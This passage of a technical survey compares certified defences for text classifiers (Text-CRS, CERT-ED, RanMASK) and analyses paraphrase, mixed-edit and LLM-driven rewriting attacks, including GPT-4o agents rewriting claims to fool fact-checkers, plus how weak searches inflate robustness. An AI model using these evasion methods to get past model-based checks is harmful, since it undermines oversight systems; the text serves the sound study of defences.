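The insertion method can in principle handle all four kinds of edit, because its radius limits changes to the vectors, whatever causes them. Zhang and colleagues recommend it when the type of attack is unknown. However, it needs strong noise, which makes training difficult. At the highest noise level, BERT reached only 50% accuracy on IMDB, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 84% when the group started from a model already trained with weak noise.

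The other three methods don't combine into one guarantee. Each uses its own random changes and its own trained classifier, so a substitution certificate from one and a deletion certificate from another don't protect a single classifier against an attacker who both substitutes and deletes. Zhang's group also reports certified accuracies for texts that five attack programs had already altered, but those certificates also apply to the neighbours of the altered text.

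### The dispute over deletions and insertions

Zhang and colleagues call the radii in Text-CRS "practical", meaning that they correspond to numbers of changed words. They write that a deletion radius of two means up to two words can be deleted while the text stays certified. Huang and colleagues argue that Text-CRS gives no such guarantee for texts longer than two words, so they left it out of their comparison with CERT-ED.

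Their objection concerns the positions. Take a text that fills all $n$ slots and delete its first word. The padding that replaces the word moves from the first slot to the last, a movement of $n-1$ slots. The other $n-1$ words each move up by one. The total is

$$(n-1) + (n-1) = 2(n-1).$$

The reordering radius $\lambda(p_A - p_B)$ can't exceed $n$, even with a unanimous vote and the largest value of $\lambda$. A deletion at the start causes a reordering of size $2(n-1)$, so it is covered only if $2(n-1) \le n$, which requires $n \le 2$. For a 50-word text, the reordering has size 98 and the radius is at most 50.

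The radius of $n$ that Huang's group allows is generous. The theorems in *Text-CRS* set $\lambda = n$ for insertions and deletions, but the noise settings listed for the experiments use $2\lambda = n$, which would halve the largest possible radius.

Huang's group also objects that an inserted word's vector may be far from the one it displaces. The insertion radii that Zhang's group reports are smaller than the largest distance between two word vectors, so some insertions would fall outside the certificate even if changes in position didn't count against the radius. *AdaptDel* repeats the criticism more mildly, saying that such certificates "typically" cover no edit distance. It comes from the same group, so it isn't independent confirmation.

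An edit guarantee of zero means that Text-CRS is not guaranteed to withstand every one-word deletion, though it may still withstand many. Deleting the word in slot $j$ of a full text is a perturbation of size $2(n-j)$, so deleting the 40th of 50 words gives a size of 20, well within a radius of 49.

### Would padding or shuffling rescue the deletion guarantee?

Two features of Text-CRS may weaken the objection. The argument below is a deduction from the published definitions, not a theorem from either paper.

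Padding reduces the total movement between slots that a deletion requires. Huang calculates the worst case, in which words fill every slot. If a text has $m$ words and the rest of the $n$ slots contain padding, the blank left by deleting the first word only has to move to slot $m$, where the padding begins. All padding vectors are identical, so it doesn't matter which blank ends up in which slot. The total movement falls from $2(n-1)$ to $2(m-1)$, which a radius of up to $n$ can cover if padding fills about half of the slots.

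For example, the guarantee covers a 43-word news item in 128 slots only if the reordering radius exceeds 84. With $\lambda = 128$, this happens when the winner leads by more than 66 percentage points. With $\lambda = 64$, the value the experimental settings suggest, even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Padding therefore makes the guarantee hold for some short texts but doesn't help with long ones.

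A complete shuffle is a much stronger remedy because it makes the original order irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to prove their theorem on combined changes. If every order is equally likely in the random copies, the attacker can move words any number of slots without affecting the vote. The reordering radius of at most $n$ is then far too small, and the distance of $2(n-1)$ no longer matters. Huang's arithmetic is correct for the radius stated in Text-CRS, but the shuffled classifier can withstand more reordering than it implies.

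A direct argument, similar to the one behind CERT-ED, shows how many deletions that is. Suppose that the attacker deletes $\delta$ words. With probability $p^\delta$, a random copy of the original turns all of those words into padding. After a complete shuffle, such copies follow the same distribution as copies of the shortened text. The winning label's share of the vote on the shortened text is therefore at least

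$$1 - \frac{1 - p_A}{p^\delta},$$

and the label keeps its majority if $1 - p_A < p^\delta/2$.

This condition doesn't depend on the length of the text. At $p = 0.5$, the middle of the three deletion settings, a vote of 99% withstands five deletions, since $0.5^5/2$ is about 0.016, which is above 0.01. A sixth deletion would lower the limit to 0.008. For a 50-word text with the same vote, the published formula gives a deletion radius of one, which seems too small.

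The rescue depends on details of the implementation:

- The text must fit into the $n$ slots. If Text-CRS has cut off the end, deleting a word pulls a previously hidden word into the last slot, and the shortened text contains something that no copy of the original could show.
- A word's vector must not depend on its position or its neighbours before the shuffle. Otherwise the vectors carry traces of the original order.
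- The classifier must treat a randomly blanked word exactly like the padding at the end. A separate record of the original length would let it tell them apart.

Insertions are harder to rescue. A complete shuffle removes the cost of moving words, but the insertion method still limits the distance between vectors, so Huang's second objection stands. The deletion method may do better against insertions than the insertion method does. If the text has a free slot, a copy of the altered text blanks the new word with probability $p$ and then looks like a copy of the original. The winner stays ahead if

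$$p_A - p_B > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

At $p = 0.7$, the strongest setting, a lead of more than 43 percentage points would withstand any one inserted word. Withstanding two would require a lead of more than 104 points, which is impossible.

With a complete shuffle, the deletion method amounts to CERT-ED without word order. The classifier can't distinguish "the critics hated it but I loved it" from "the critics loved it but I hated it", because both contain the same words. Zhang's deletion results, between 86.0% and 94.6%, suggest that word order matters little for most news topics and reviews. On tasks where it does matter, the shuffle that would restore the guarantee would also remove information the classifier needs.

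## Attacks by paraphrase, sentence structure and mixed edits

An attacker can also rewrite a whole sentence. Changing "The critics praised the film" to "The film was praised by the critics" keeps the meaning but takes four word edits: two substitutions to swap "critics" and "film", and two insertions to add "was" and "by". At the deletion rates that Huang and colleagues highlight, CERT-ED's median certified radius is two on both AG News and IMDB, so a typical CERT-ED certificate on those datasets doesn't cover the passive version. Substitution certificates, including RanMASK's, don't cover it either, because they don't allow insertions.

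A larger radius wouldn't help a sentiment classifier. "The critics panned the film" means the opposite of the original but is only one edit away, closer than the passive version, which keeps the original meaning. Any radius that covers the passive version therefore also covers the sentence with the opposite meaning.

In long texts, a certificate can cover a little rewriting. CERT-ED's median radius of eight edits on SatNews covers two changes of this size in a 385-word article, but not a rewrite of the whole article. An attacker may also add a new sentence without changing the original ones, which Goyal and colleagues count as a sentence-level attack. Adding a ten-word sentence takes ten insertions, which exceeds that median radius.

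The word "syntactic" has two uses in this literature. In *DAMASHA*, Teja, Krishna and colleagues (2025) call misspellings, changed punctuation, invisible characters and random capitals "syntactical" attacks. These change how words are written but keep the sentence structure. In the linguistic sense, a syntactic attack changes the structure, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

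### Paraphrases with a chosen structure

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced SCPN, a network that rewrites a sentence in a structure chosen by the user. Its training data came from an existing collection of over 50 million sentence pairs. Each pair consists of an English sentence from a Czech–English corpus and an English machine translation of its Czech counterpart, so the two usually say the same thing in slightly different ways.

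A parser then labels the grammatical structure of both sentences. During training, SCPN receives the first sentence and the parse of the second, and learns to produce the second. It thus learns to give its output the structure specified by the parse.

An attacker doesn't have a full parse of a sentence that hasn't been written yet, so Iyyer's group lets the user supply a template containing only the top two levels of the parse. For "She drove home", the template is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. A separate network expands the template into a full parse, and SCPN generates a matching sentence. Not every template suits every sentence, so a filter discards outputs that share too few word sequences with the original or score too low on an automatic measure of similarity.

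Only 51.6% of the paraphrases had the requested template. In a test on 100 pairs, crowdworkers accepted about 82% of the outputs as paraphrases, although they found some of these ungrammatical. Ordinary back-translation, which translates a sentence into Czech and back without controlling its structure, did equally well.

Iyyer's group attacked two recurrent networks, one that classified the sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) and one that judged how two sentences relate (SICK). They generated paraphrases from ten randomly chosen templates per sentence and called an example broken if the classifier was right on the original but wrong on at least one paraphrase. Crowdworkers labelled 100 adversarial examples from each attack. The "valid" column gives the percentage for which their label matched the original's.

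| Attack and dataset | Broken (%) | Valid (%) | Broken after training on paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN, SST | 41.8 | 77.1 | 31.4 |
| Back-translation, SST | 20.2 | 68.1 | 20.0 |
| SCPN, SICK | 33.8 | 77.7 | 19.8 |
| Back-translation, SICK | 20.4 | 81.0 | 11.2 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the sentiment classifier was only 83.1% accurate on unaltered sentences. But the attack was also weak, because it tried ten paraphrases without using the classifier's scores to choose between them, whereas TextFooler makes hundreds or thousands of queries and uses the scores to guide each step.

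Training on SCPN's paraphrases reduced the number of broken examples, though by only a quarter on SST, and left accuracy on unaltered text almost unchanged. The attack and the extra training data used the same templates, so the gain may not carry over to other sentence structures, as Iyyer and colleagues acknowledge.

One of their successful attacks turns "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". Ignoring punctuation, each sentence has nine words, and the two are nine word edits apart. Nine edits are enough to replace every word, so a certificate for nine edits would cover every nine-word sentence. It could hold only if the classifier gave all those sentences the same label.

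About a quarter of SCPN's adversarial examples failed the validity check. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) likewise finds it harder to preserve meaning when an attack rewrites a whole sentence than when it replaces single words.

### From style transfer to language models

Style transfer rewrites a text in a different style, for example more formally, while trying to preserve its content. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) reports a 2021 observation that style is irrelevant to many classification tasks, which makes it convenient for an attacker to change. A positive review is still positive after an attacker makes it more formal, but the classifier may have seen few formal reviews in training. The survey also describes a 2024 method that uses style transfer to give an attack more texts to search.

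Style transfer programs offer limited control over what changes besides style. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) studies backdoor attacks, where the attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data, and suggests that some style transfers may have changed the text's correct label.

Large language models can now change structure, wording and style at once. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used two copies of GPT-4o to attack fact-checking systems. These systems label a claim true or false, like a classifier, but most first search the web for evidence. The attacker sees the label but no confidence score, and may submit ten versions of each claim.

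One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim. A valid rewrite must pass four automatic checks: two similarity scores, a GPT-4o check that the central assertion is unchanged, and a smaller model's check that the text is coherent. If the rewrite fails a check or doesn't fool the target, a second copy of GPT-4o revises the first copy's instructions based on all the attempts so far. The attack costs 30 to 50 cents per claim.

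Bethany's group tested 500 political claims on each of four systems. The success rates in the table appear to count only the claims that a system judged correctly before the attack. If so, the accuracy after the attack can be calculated from the two columns before it. The last column gives the success rate when another language model first simplifies the text.

| System | Accuracy before attack (%) | Attack success (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Success with simplification (%) |
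|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.2 | 19.95 | 69 | 10.43 |
| ICL | 71.2 | 30.35 | 50 | 10.57 |
| Verifact | 82.4 | 40.34 | 49 | 20.77 |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0 | 97.02 | 2 | 58.28 |

ClaimBuster, an older system, looks up claims by matching words. Bethany's group counted its "not enough information" replies as errors, so the 97% includes cases in which rewording merely stopped it from finding the evidence. Perplexity's lead is also limited evidence of robustness, because about 85% of the claims in the full dataset are false. A system that rejected every claim would be nearly as accurate as Perplexity, and no rewrite could change its answers.

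For comparison, CLARE, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler succeeded on at most 3.90% of claims against the three modern systems. These word-based attacks need confidence scores, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a substitute classifier and tested the resulting claims on the fact-checkers. They also limited these attacks to ten queries, although TextFooler can need thousands. The results therefore don't show that rewriting is ten times as effective as changing words.

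Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven but attribute most of the gap to the rewriting itself, noting that rewriting without revised instructions still succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92% of claims. But this version of the attack also queries the target directly and gets ten attempts, so it isolates the benefit of the second GPT-4o, not that of direct access. Some attempts may also have succeeded by chance, because a system that combines live search with a language model may not always give the same answer to the same claim.

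The successful rewrites differed from the original claims by 70 to 86 character edits on average, while the claims themselves averaged 103 characters. The rewrites were longer, harder to read and used more hedging words such as "reportedly" and "potentially". A hedge can weaken a claim enough to change whether it is true, and no human judged the attack's actual outputs.

### How changes combine

Mixed attacks combine several kinds of change in one text. CLARE, from Li and colleagues, stays at the level of words and uses three actions:

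- Replace hides one word and fills the gap, as when "The movie is fantastic" becomes "The movie is amazing".
- Insert adds a gap between two words and fills it, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend".
- Merge hides two neighbouring words and puts a single word in their place.

For each action, CLARE uses a masked language model to propose words that fit the gap and a similarity measure to exclude those that change the text too much. It picks the remaining word that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label, then sets the order in which to apply the actions. A merge usually counts as two word edits, since one word disappears and another changes.

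*Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that uses insertion, deletion and replacement. Replacement alone can produce only texts of the same length as the original, while the three operations together can produce any text. Guo and colleagues assume the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how a small change to each word vector would affect the loss.

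This calculation works for replacing a word but not directly for inserting or deleting one, because a position that doesn't exist has no vector to change. Guo's group solves the problem by training the classifier with a blank token inserted at random places, so that it learns to ignore the token. To insert a word, the attack adds a blank and replaces it with a word that raises the loss. To delete a word, the attack estimates which one would raise the loss most if replaced by a blank, and removes it.

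On 1,000 IMDB reviews, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.4% to 3.5% while changing 1.3% of the tokens. HotFlip, which mainly replaces words, reduced it to 8.2% while changing 2.7%. On the three other datasets, accuracy was also 1.5 to 4.4 points lower under the new attack than under HotFlip. The extra operations seem to help, though training with the blank token may have made the classifier easier or harder to fool.

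In an average IMDB review, 1.3% of the tokens amounts to about three edits, only one more than CERT-ED's median certified radius on that dataset. CERT-ED's certificates already cover such mixtures of word edits. Attacks that combine word changes with rewritten sentences are harder to handle.

Suppose a sentiment classifier scores each text and calls it positive if the score is above zero. Suppose also that changing "praised" to "lauded" lowers the score by 0.6 and using the passive voice lowers it by 0.7.

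| Text | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The critics praised the film | 1.0 | Positive |
| The critics lauded the film | 0.4 | Positive |
| The film was praised by the critics | 0.3 | Positive |
| The film was lauded by the critics | −0.3 | Negative |

A mixed attack can succeed on a sentence where a synonym attack and a syntactic attack each fail. Suppose a classifier withstands the synonym attack on 90 of 100 texts and the syntactic attack on 80. It then withstands both on at least 70 texts when the evaluator runs them separately, but an attacker who combines the changes could still succeed on all 70. The separate results show only that the classifier can withstand a combined attack on at most 80 texts, provided that attack also finds every success of the separate ones.

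MAYA, a 2021 attack, splits a sentence into phrases, paraphrases them, and also changes individual words, according to *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023). After each round, it uses the classifier's scores to choose the most promising version to keep, so a paraphrase that doesn't fool the classifier can still be the starting point for the next change.

Teja and colleagues mix only changes to spelling, characters, punctuation and capitals. Their task is to find the passages that a language model wrote in a partly human-written text, and they count a passage as found if the prediction overlaps it by at least 30%. A model trained on unaltered texts and single attacks found 42% of the passages in mixed-attack texts it had not trained on. A model trained on every attack, including the mixed ones, found 45.7% of the passages in the whole test set. The small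 difference suggests that robustness to single changes carried over to the mixture. However, the first model had trained on every type of change in the mixture, so this was an easy test of robustness to unseen attacks.

Their results for single attacks are hard to reconcile with the overall figure. The model found 47% of passages in unaltered texts and 31% to 36% under each of the five single attacks. Even if it had found every passage in the mixed-attack texts, the average over all seven versions would be only 44.6%. The single-attack results probably come from a different set-up, so we can't use them to tell whether mixing makes the attack stronger.

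### One defence against several levels of change

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested one defence against attacks on characters, words and whole sentences. A BERT detector flags texts that look altered. The defence then replaces a quarter of the words in each flagged text with random synonyms before a second BERT classifies it. The table shows accuracy on SST-2, where the classifier scored 92.6% on unaltered sentences without the defence and 92.4% with it. The last column shows what share of the accuracy lost to each attack the defence recovered.

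| Attack | What it changes | No defence (%) | With defence (%) | Loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 19.8 | 61.7 | 58 |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | 30.6 | 67.7 | 60 |
| TextFooler | Words | 36.2 | 72.3 | 64 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 11.8 | 65.1 | 66 |
| Genetic attack | Words | 43.2 | 73.2 | 61 |
| SCPN | Sentence structure | 71.8 | 81.8 | 49 |
| GAN | Whole sentence | 79.1 | 85.4 | 48 |

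The GAN attack generates new sentences with a neural network. GAN and SCPN did the least damage, but the defence recovered the smallest share of the damage they did. The pattern was the same on MR, a dataset of film-review sentences, where the defence recovered 34% of the loss under SCPN and 71% under TextFooler. On MNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, it recovered 56% under SCPN and 80% under TextFooler.

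BERT's 71.8% under SCPN is weak evidence that it resists paraphrases. SCPN sometimes changed the meaning greatly, so Wang's group required its outputs to stay above a similarity threshold, and the group describes SCPN's success rate under that threshold as very low. Many of the outputs were also clumsy. In one, an "easygoing blend of comedy and romance" became an "easytravel mixture", and the statement around it became a question.

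This clumsiness also helps the defence. After training on examples from the same attack, the detector distinguished SCPN's outputs from unaltered SST-2 sentences with 95.0% accuracy. Rewrites by a current language model may be much harder to spot. Bethany's group measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. It averaged 207 for the original claims and between 73 and 111 for the successful rewrites, so a detector that looks for strange wording might flag the human-written originals first.

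Wang's group also compared four ways of randomizing the input. In this test, the defender used no detector and randomized every text the attack submitted during its search. The classifier was trained on both randomized and ordinary texts, and the figures are again accuracy on SST-2 in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Random synonyms | Random adverbs | Masked-word predictions | Back-translation |
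|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 19.8 | 63.8 | 55.0 | 62.9 | 58.8 |
| TextFooler | 36.2 | 77.2 | 52.5 | 68.5 | 38.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8 | 69.6 | 38.5 | 60.5 | 9.0 |
| SCPN | 71.8 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 82.1 | 73.0 |

Back-translation was the weakest defence against SCPN, improving accuracy by only 1.2 points. It had appeared to be the best of the four overall when the group applied it to finished adversarial examples, where it raised accuracy from 71.8% to 82.7% for SCPN and from 36.2% to 76.3% for TextFooler. Back-translation destroys many adversarial examples that were found without it, but an attacker who can include the translator in the search finds others that still fool the classifier.

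The same doubt applies to the simplification defence in Bethany's tests, which roughly halved the success rates of Perplexity's and Verifact's attackers. The group describes how simplification affected the readability of the attack's rewrites, which suggests that the group found those rewrites before adding the simplifier. An attacker who can query the simplified system might look for rewrites that still work after simplification.

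*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* proposes AdvFooler, which adds randomness inside the network so that the scores shift slightly between queries. AdvFooler had the second-best accuracy under MAYA among the defences compared. It works by disrupting attacks that rank candidates by score. Attacks such as Bethany's use only the final label, so small score shifts would probably disrupt them much less.

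Few other results allow a comparison across attack levels. Wang's group also tested adversarial training, SAFER and DISP, which restores altered words, but only against TextFooler. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, built a benchmark from nine attacks, all of which change characters or words. They mention SCPN, a sentence-level attack, but don't include it, so the benchmark doesn't test defences against rewritten sentences.

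### What a certificate for paraphrases would need

A certificate for paraphrases would replace $B_r(x)$, the set of texts within $r$ edits of $x$ that Huang and colleagues use, with a set $P(x)$ that contains every paraphrase of $x$. A program can check whether two texts are within six edits, but there is no comparable rule for whether they mean the same thing. The checks that Bethany's group uses could serve as that rule, since they accept or reject any given rewrite, but the certificate would then be only as meaningful as GPT-4o's judgement and the chosen similarity thresholds.

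A proof also needs a way to reason about every member of the set without generating them all. Randomized smoothing suggests one. Suppose that the defender classifies many random paraphrases of the submitted text and takes the majority answer. Let $Q_x$ be the distribution from which the defender draws them, and suppose that for every $x'$ in $P(x)$ the probabilities of any event under $Q_x$ and $Q_{x'}$ differ by at most $\tau$. No label's share of the vote can then change by more than $\tau$, so the leading label stays ahead if

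$$p_A - p_B > 2\tau.$$

CERT-ED's proof for substitutions has the same form, with $\tau = 1 - p^r$, because random deletion is simple enough that one can calculate how much the copies of two texts overlap. An ideal paraphraser would produce the same distribution for all texts with the same meaning, so $\tau$ would be zero and any lead would be enough. A real language model's paraphrases depend on the input's wording, and measuring $\tau$ on known paraphrases does not bound it for a paraphrase an attacker has yet to write.

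SAFER, CISS, RanMASK, CERT-ED, AdaptDel, Text-CRS and the interval-bound methods do not certify robustness to free paraphrase. CluCERT groups its random variants by meaning, but its certificate is still measured in changed words. Any proof of robustness to paraphrase would have to assume an exact definition of $P(x)$, and an attacker could look for paraphrases that the definition leaves out.

Narrower guarantees are possible. If a fixed version of SCPN always gives the same output for the same sentence and template, an evaluator can run the classifier on its outputs for all 20 templates that Iyyer's group selected. If the label never changes, the classifier is proven robust to those 20 paraphrases. A defender could also convert every passive clause to the active voice before classification. The classifier must then give the active and passive versions of a sentence the same label whenever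 the conversion produces identical text for both. An attacker could still move a clause to the front of the sentence, split the sentence in two, or ask a language model for a rewrite that uses neither the 20 templates nor the passive.

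## How weak attacks make a defence look robust

When no certificate covers a set of perturbations, the only evidence that a text classifier is robust to them is that attacks have failed. An attack can fail because its search space contains no adversarial example or because the search missed one, and the input counts towards empirical robust accuracy in either case.

### Why a search finds nothing

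The simplest reason is that the attack is allowed too few queries. TextFooler ranks words by deleting each in turn, so on an IMDB review of average length it makes 231 queries before it tries any synonyms. Under a limit of 200 queries, almost any classifier would seem to withstand it.

A search can also waste queries. Many attacks rank the words once, at the start, although the first substitution may change which of the other words matter. *Searching for a Search Method* recommends this shortcut when time is short or the text is long, and otherwise recommends particle swarm search or beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts as candidates. In *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) instead re-estimate which positions are important as query results come in. They report more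 successes than earlier attacks, with far fewer queries.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified a subtler cause in image classifiers. An attacker who has the model's parameters can follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Some defences make the gradient useless but leave the classifier as fragile as before. Seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on this effect, and the paper's attacks broke six of them completely and one partly.

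Most attacks on text follow confidence scores instead of gradients, but a defence can hide those too. Suppose the correct label's raw score leads by 20 and a synonym cuts the lead to 18. Both leads give a confidence above 99.999998%, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, so the attack detects no progress and may discard a useful substitute. If the attacker divides the raw scores by 10 before converting them, the confidences become 88.1% and 85.8%, and the search can continue.

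Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that overconfident text classifiers looked robust until the attacker rescaled their scores. They also found that changing the temperature during training can bring real gains in robustness. TTSO's large lead in Wang and Lin's benchmark may therefore be partly real, but only an attack with rescaled scores could show how much.

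### Averaging over a random defence

Random outputs also make it harder for an attack to identify which edits help. When Huang and colleagues attacked CERT-ED, they based each prediction on 100 random copies of the input. Suppose the correct label has 90% of the vote, deleting one word would lower this by two percentage points, and deleting another would change nothing. An estimate from 100 copies has a standard error of three points, so an attack that tries each deletion once would rank the two words correctly only about 68% of the time.

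The remedy, which Athalye's group used against random image defences, is to attack the average. Let $\phi(x')$ stand for the random copies of a changed text $x'$, $f_b$ for the classifier that reads each copy, and $L$ for the loss. The attacker looks for the text with the highest expected loss,

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \phi(x')}\big[L(f_b(z), y)\big],$$

and estimates the expectation from many copies. In the example, 25 queries for each deletion provide 2,500 copies, and the attack then ranks the two words correctly 99% of the time.

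Ranking 231 words by averaging 25 queries for each takes 5,775 queries, so a query limit that suits an ordinary classifier may be far too low for a randomised one. An attacker who has the model can avoid most of these queries by applying the same random deletions to both versions of the text. If the two-point drop comes from copies that switch from right to wrong, 100 shared copies show the drop 87% of the time and never reverse the ranking.

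For RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel, Huang's group used existing attack programs and described neither adjustment. These attacks were direct but not adaptive. Some attacks also succeed by chance because the votes are random, so one can't tell in advance how much an adaptive attack would lower the results.

### Transferred and direct attacks on the same defences

The table shows accuracy on AG News in per cent, with RanMASK and CERT-ED both hiding or deleting 90% of the words.

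| Attack | Transfer, RanMASK | Transfer, CERT-ED | Direct, no defence | Direct, RanMASK | Direct, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 90.4 | 90.3 | 29.5 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| BAE-Insert | 86.5 | 86.7 | 58.5 | 79.6 | 78.1 |
| BERT-Attack | 88.3 | 89.0 | 29.0 | 45.1 | 54.4 |
| TextFooler | 90.8 | 89.7 | 22.1 | 48.5 | 56.1 |
| DeepWordBug | 82.8 | 81.5 | 43.5 | 47.7 | 56.9 |

Under transfer attacks, the two defences perform almost equally well, and neither falls below 80%. Direct attacks, which query the defended classifier, lower every figure. They also reverse the ranking under TextFooler, where RanMASK goes from about a point ahead to almost eight points behind.

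TextFooler stops as soon as the undefended classifier makes a mistake, so the resulting text may only barely fool that model. CERT-ED takes a vote over many copies of the text, each with words randomly deleted. If the attack has replaced five words, 59% of those copies contain none of the replacements. An attack that targets CERT-ED directly keeps replacing words until the vote changes.

The two tests also use different texts. Huang's group ran the direct attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts, but the transfer test includes only texts on which the attack had fooled the undefended classifier. TextFooler lowered that classifier's accuracy from 94.5% to 22.1%, so about 724 of the 1,000 texts would qualify.

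This selection can make the sample easier or harder to classify. It removes texts that the undefended classifier got wrong before the attack, which are probably difficult for any classifier, and texts on which the attack failed, which are probably easy. In the TextFooler test on AG News, RanMASK correctly classified 94.1% of the unmodified transfer texts, compared with 91.7% of the random sample. In the CLARE test on SatNews, it correctly classified 72.2% and 91.2% respectively.

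Selection can't explain most of the gap under TextFooler. RanMASK survived the direct attack on 485 of the 1,000 texts. Even if all 485 were among the 724, its accuracy on the 724 would be 67%, about 24 points below its transfer result. The same calculation for CERT-ED gives at most 77%, about 12 points below its transfer result. Both bounds assume that the transfer texts came from the same 1,000, which seems likely from the numbers, though the paper doesn't state it.

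Some transfer samples are also tiny. For BAE-Insert on Spam-assassin, RanMASK scored 91.49% and CERT-ED 89.36%. These percentages match 43 and 42 correct answers out of 47, a difference of one email.

### The "unseen" attacks on Text-CRS

Zhang and colleagues tested Text-CRS against what they call unseen attacks. For each dataset and model, they generated 1,000 adversarial examples that fooled an undefended classifier, then ran the defended classifiers on 500 of them per attack. The attacks never queried Text-CRS, so the experiment is a transfer test.

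The table gives averages in per cent over the datasets and models tested. The figures for Text-CRS count only correct answers with a certificate. SAFER and CISS provide certificates only for substitution, so their figures for the last four attacks count every correct answer.

| Attack | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 86.5 | 57.5 | 88.0 |
| WordReorder | 80.0 | 65.5 | 86.9 |
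| SynonymInsert | 71.8 | 58.0 | 79.3 |
| BAE-Insert | 75.7 | 59.1 | 77.1 |
| InputReduction | 66.8 | 54.3 | 77.1 |
| Average | 76.2 | 58.9 | 81.7 |

SynonymInsert adds synonyms of words that are already in the text. Zhang's group describes the 81.7% as a 64% improvement on earlier methods. It gets that number by counting SAFER as 0% on the four attacks for which SAFER has no certificate, which reduces SAFER's average to 17.3%. This is a legitimate comparison of what the methods can prove, but SAFER still classified 76.2% of the altered texts correctly, only 5.5 points below Text-CRS's certified accuracy.

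The low average for CISS comes largely from IMDB, where it scored between 24.8% and 33.0%. Without IMDB, CISS averages 73.8%. The IMDB scores are below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two labels, although CISS had a certified accuracy above 82% on unaltered IMDB reviews. The examples may have transferred unusually well, or the set-up may have been faulty.

The attacks are also less "unseen" than the name implies. For each attack, Zhang's group used the version of Text-CRS designed for that kind of edit, such as the deletion classifier against InputReduction. A defender who doesn't know what kind of edit to expect can't do this. The insertion classifier, used against every attack, had an average certified accuracy of 78.1%.

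A paper can reuse another paper's transfer result without saying that it came from a transfer test. Bouri and Saoud list Text-CRS at 84.4% under TextFooler on 500 IMDB reviews. Zhang's transfer test gave the same figure for BERT on 500 altered IMDB reviews, so Bouri and Saoud probably took it from there. If they attacked their own classifier directly, its 90.6% came from a harder test than the 84.4% did.

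### When the clock decides

Direct attacks on randomized smoothing are slow because every query requires many classifications. Huang's group estimates that its attacks for the CERT-ED paper took 200 days of GPU time. To save time, the group stopped any attack that hadn't succeeded within ten minutes and counted the text as having withstood it.

On SatNews, every CLARE attack on RanMASK and CERT-ED ran out of time, so both defences scored the same under CLARE as on unaltered articles, 91.2% for RanMASK and 93.2% for CERT-ED. CERT-ED's two-point lead is therefore not evidence that it resists CLARE better. RanMASK also scored exactly 91.2% under BAE-Insert, probably because of the time limit. BAE-Insert lowered the undefended classifier's accuracy from 95.5% to 58.6%.

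Published running times suggest that CLARE could search little in ten minutes. RanMASK took 17.8 seconds to certify a SatNews article using 5,000 copies, so a prediction from 100 copies should take about 0.36 seconds. That allows about 1,700 predictions in ten minutes, and fewer once the time for CLARE's own language model is included. CLARE can replace, insert or merge at nearly every position, so a 385-word article has about 1,150 possible actions, each with several candidate words. CLARE could therefore hardly have finished one pass against RanMASK. CERT-ED is faster and would allow about 5,200 predictions, which is still few for a search of this size.

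Equal time limits can also produce unequal attacks, because an attack can make more queries against a faster defence. On AG News, CLARE averaged 4,253 queries per text against RanMASK and 8,891 against CERT-ED, with a limit of 10,000 queries. RanMASK's accuracy was 77.3% and CERT-ED's was 67.9%. Huang and colleagues attribute CERT-ED's lower score to the stronger attack that its speed allowed.

Huang and colleagues partly checked this in their later AdaptDel paper, where they limited every attack to 3,000 queries but gave it two hours. The table compares accuracy on IMDB in both papers, in per cent. FreeLB is one of the uncertified defences from Wang and Lin's benchmark.

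| Attack | RanMASK, 10 minutes | CERT-ED, 10 minutes | RanMASK, 2 hours | CERT-ED, 2 hours | AdaptDel, 2 hours | FreeLB, 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 85.5 | 82.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| BAE-Insert | 81.9 | 71.1 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 66.0 | 73.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 52.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 6.0 |
| TextFooler | 53.0 | 54.0 | 43.0 | 53.0 | 48.5 | 10.0 |
| DeepWordBug | 45.9 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 48.5 |

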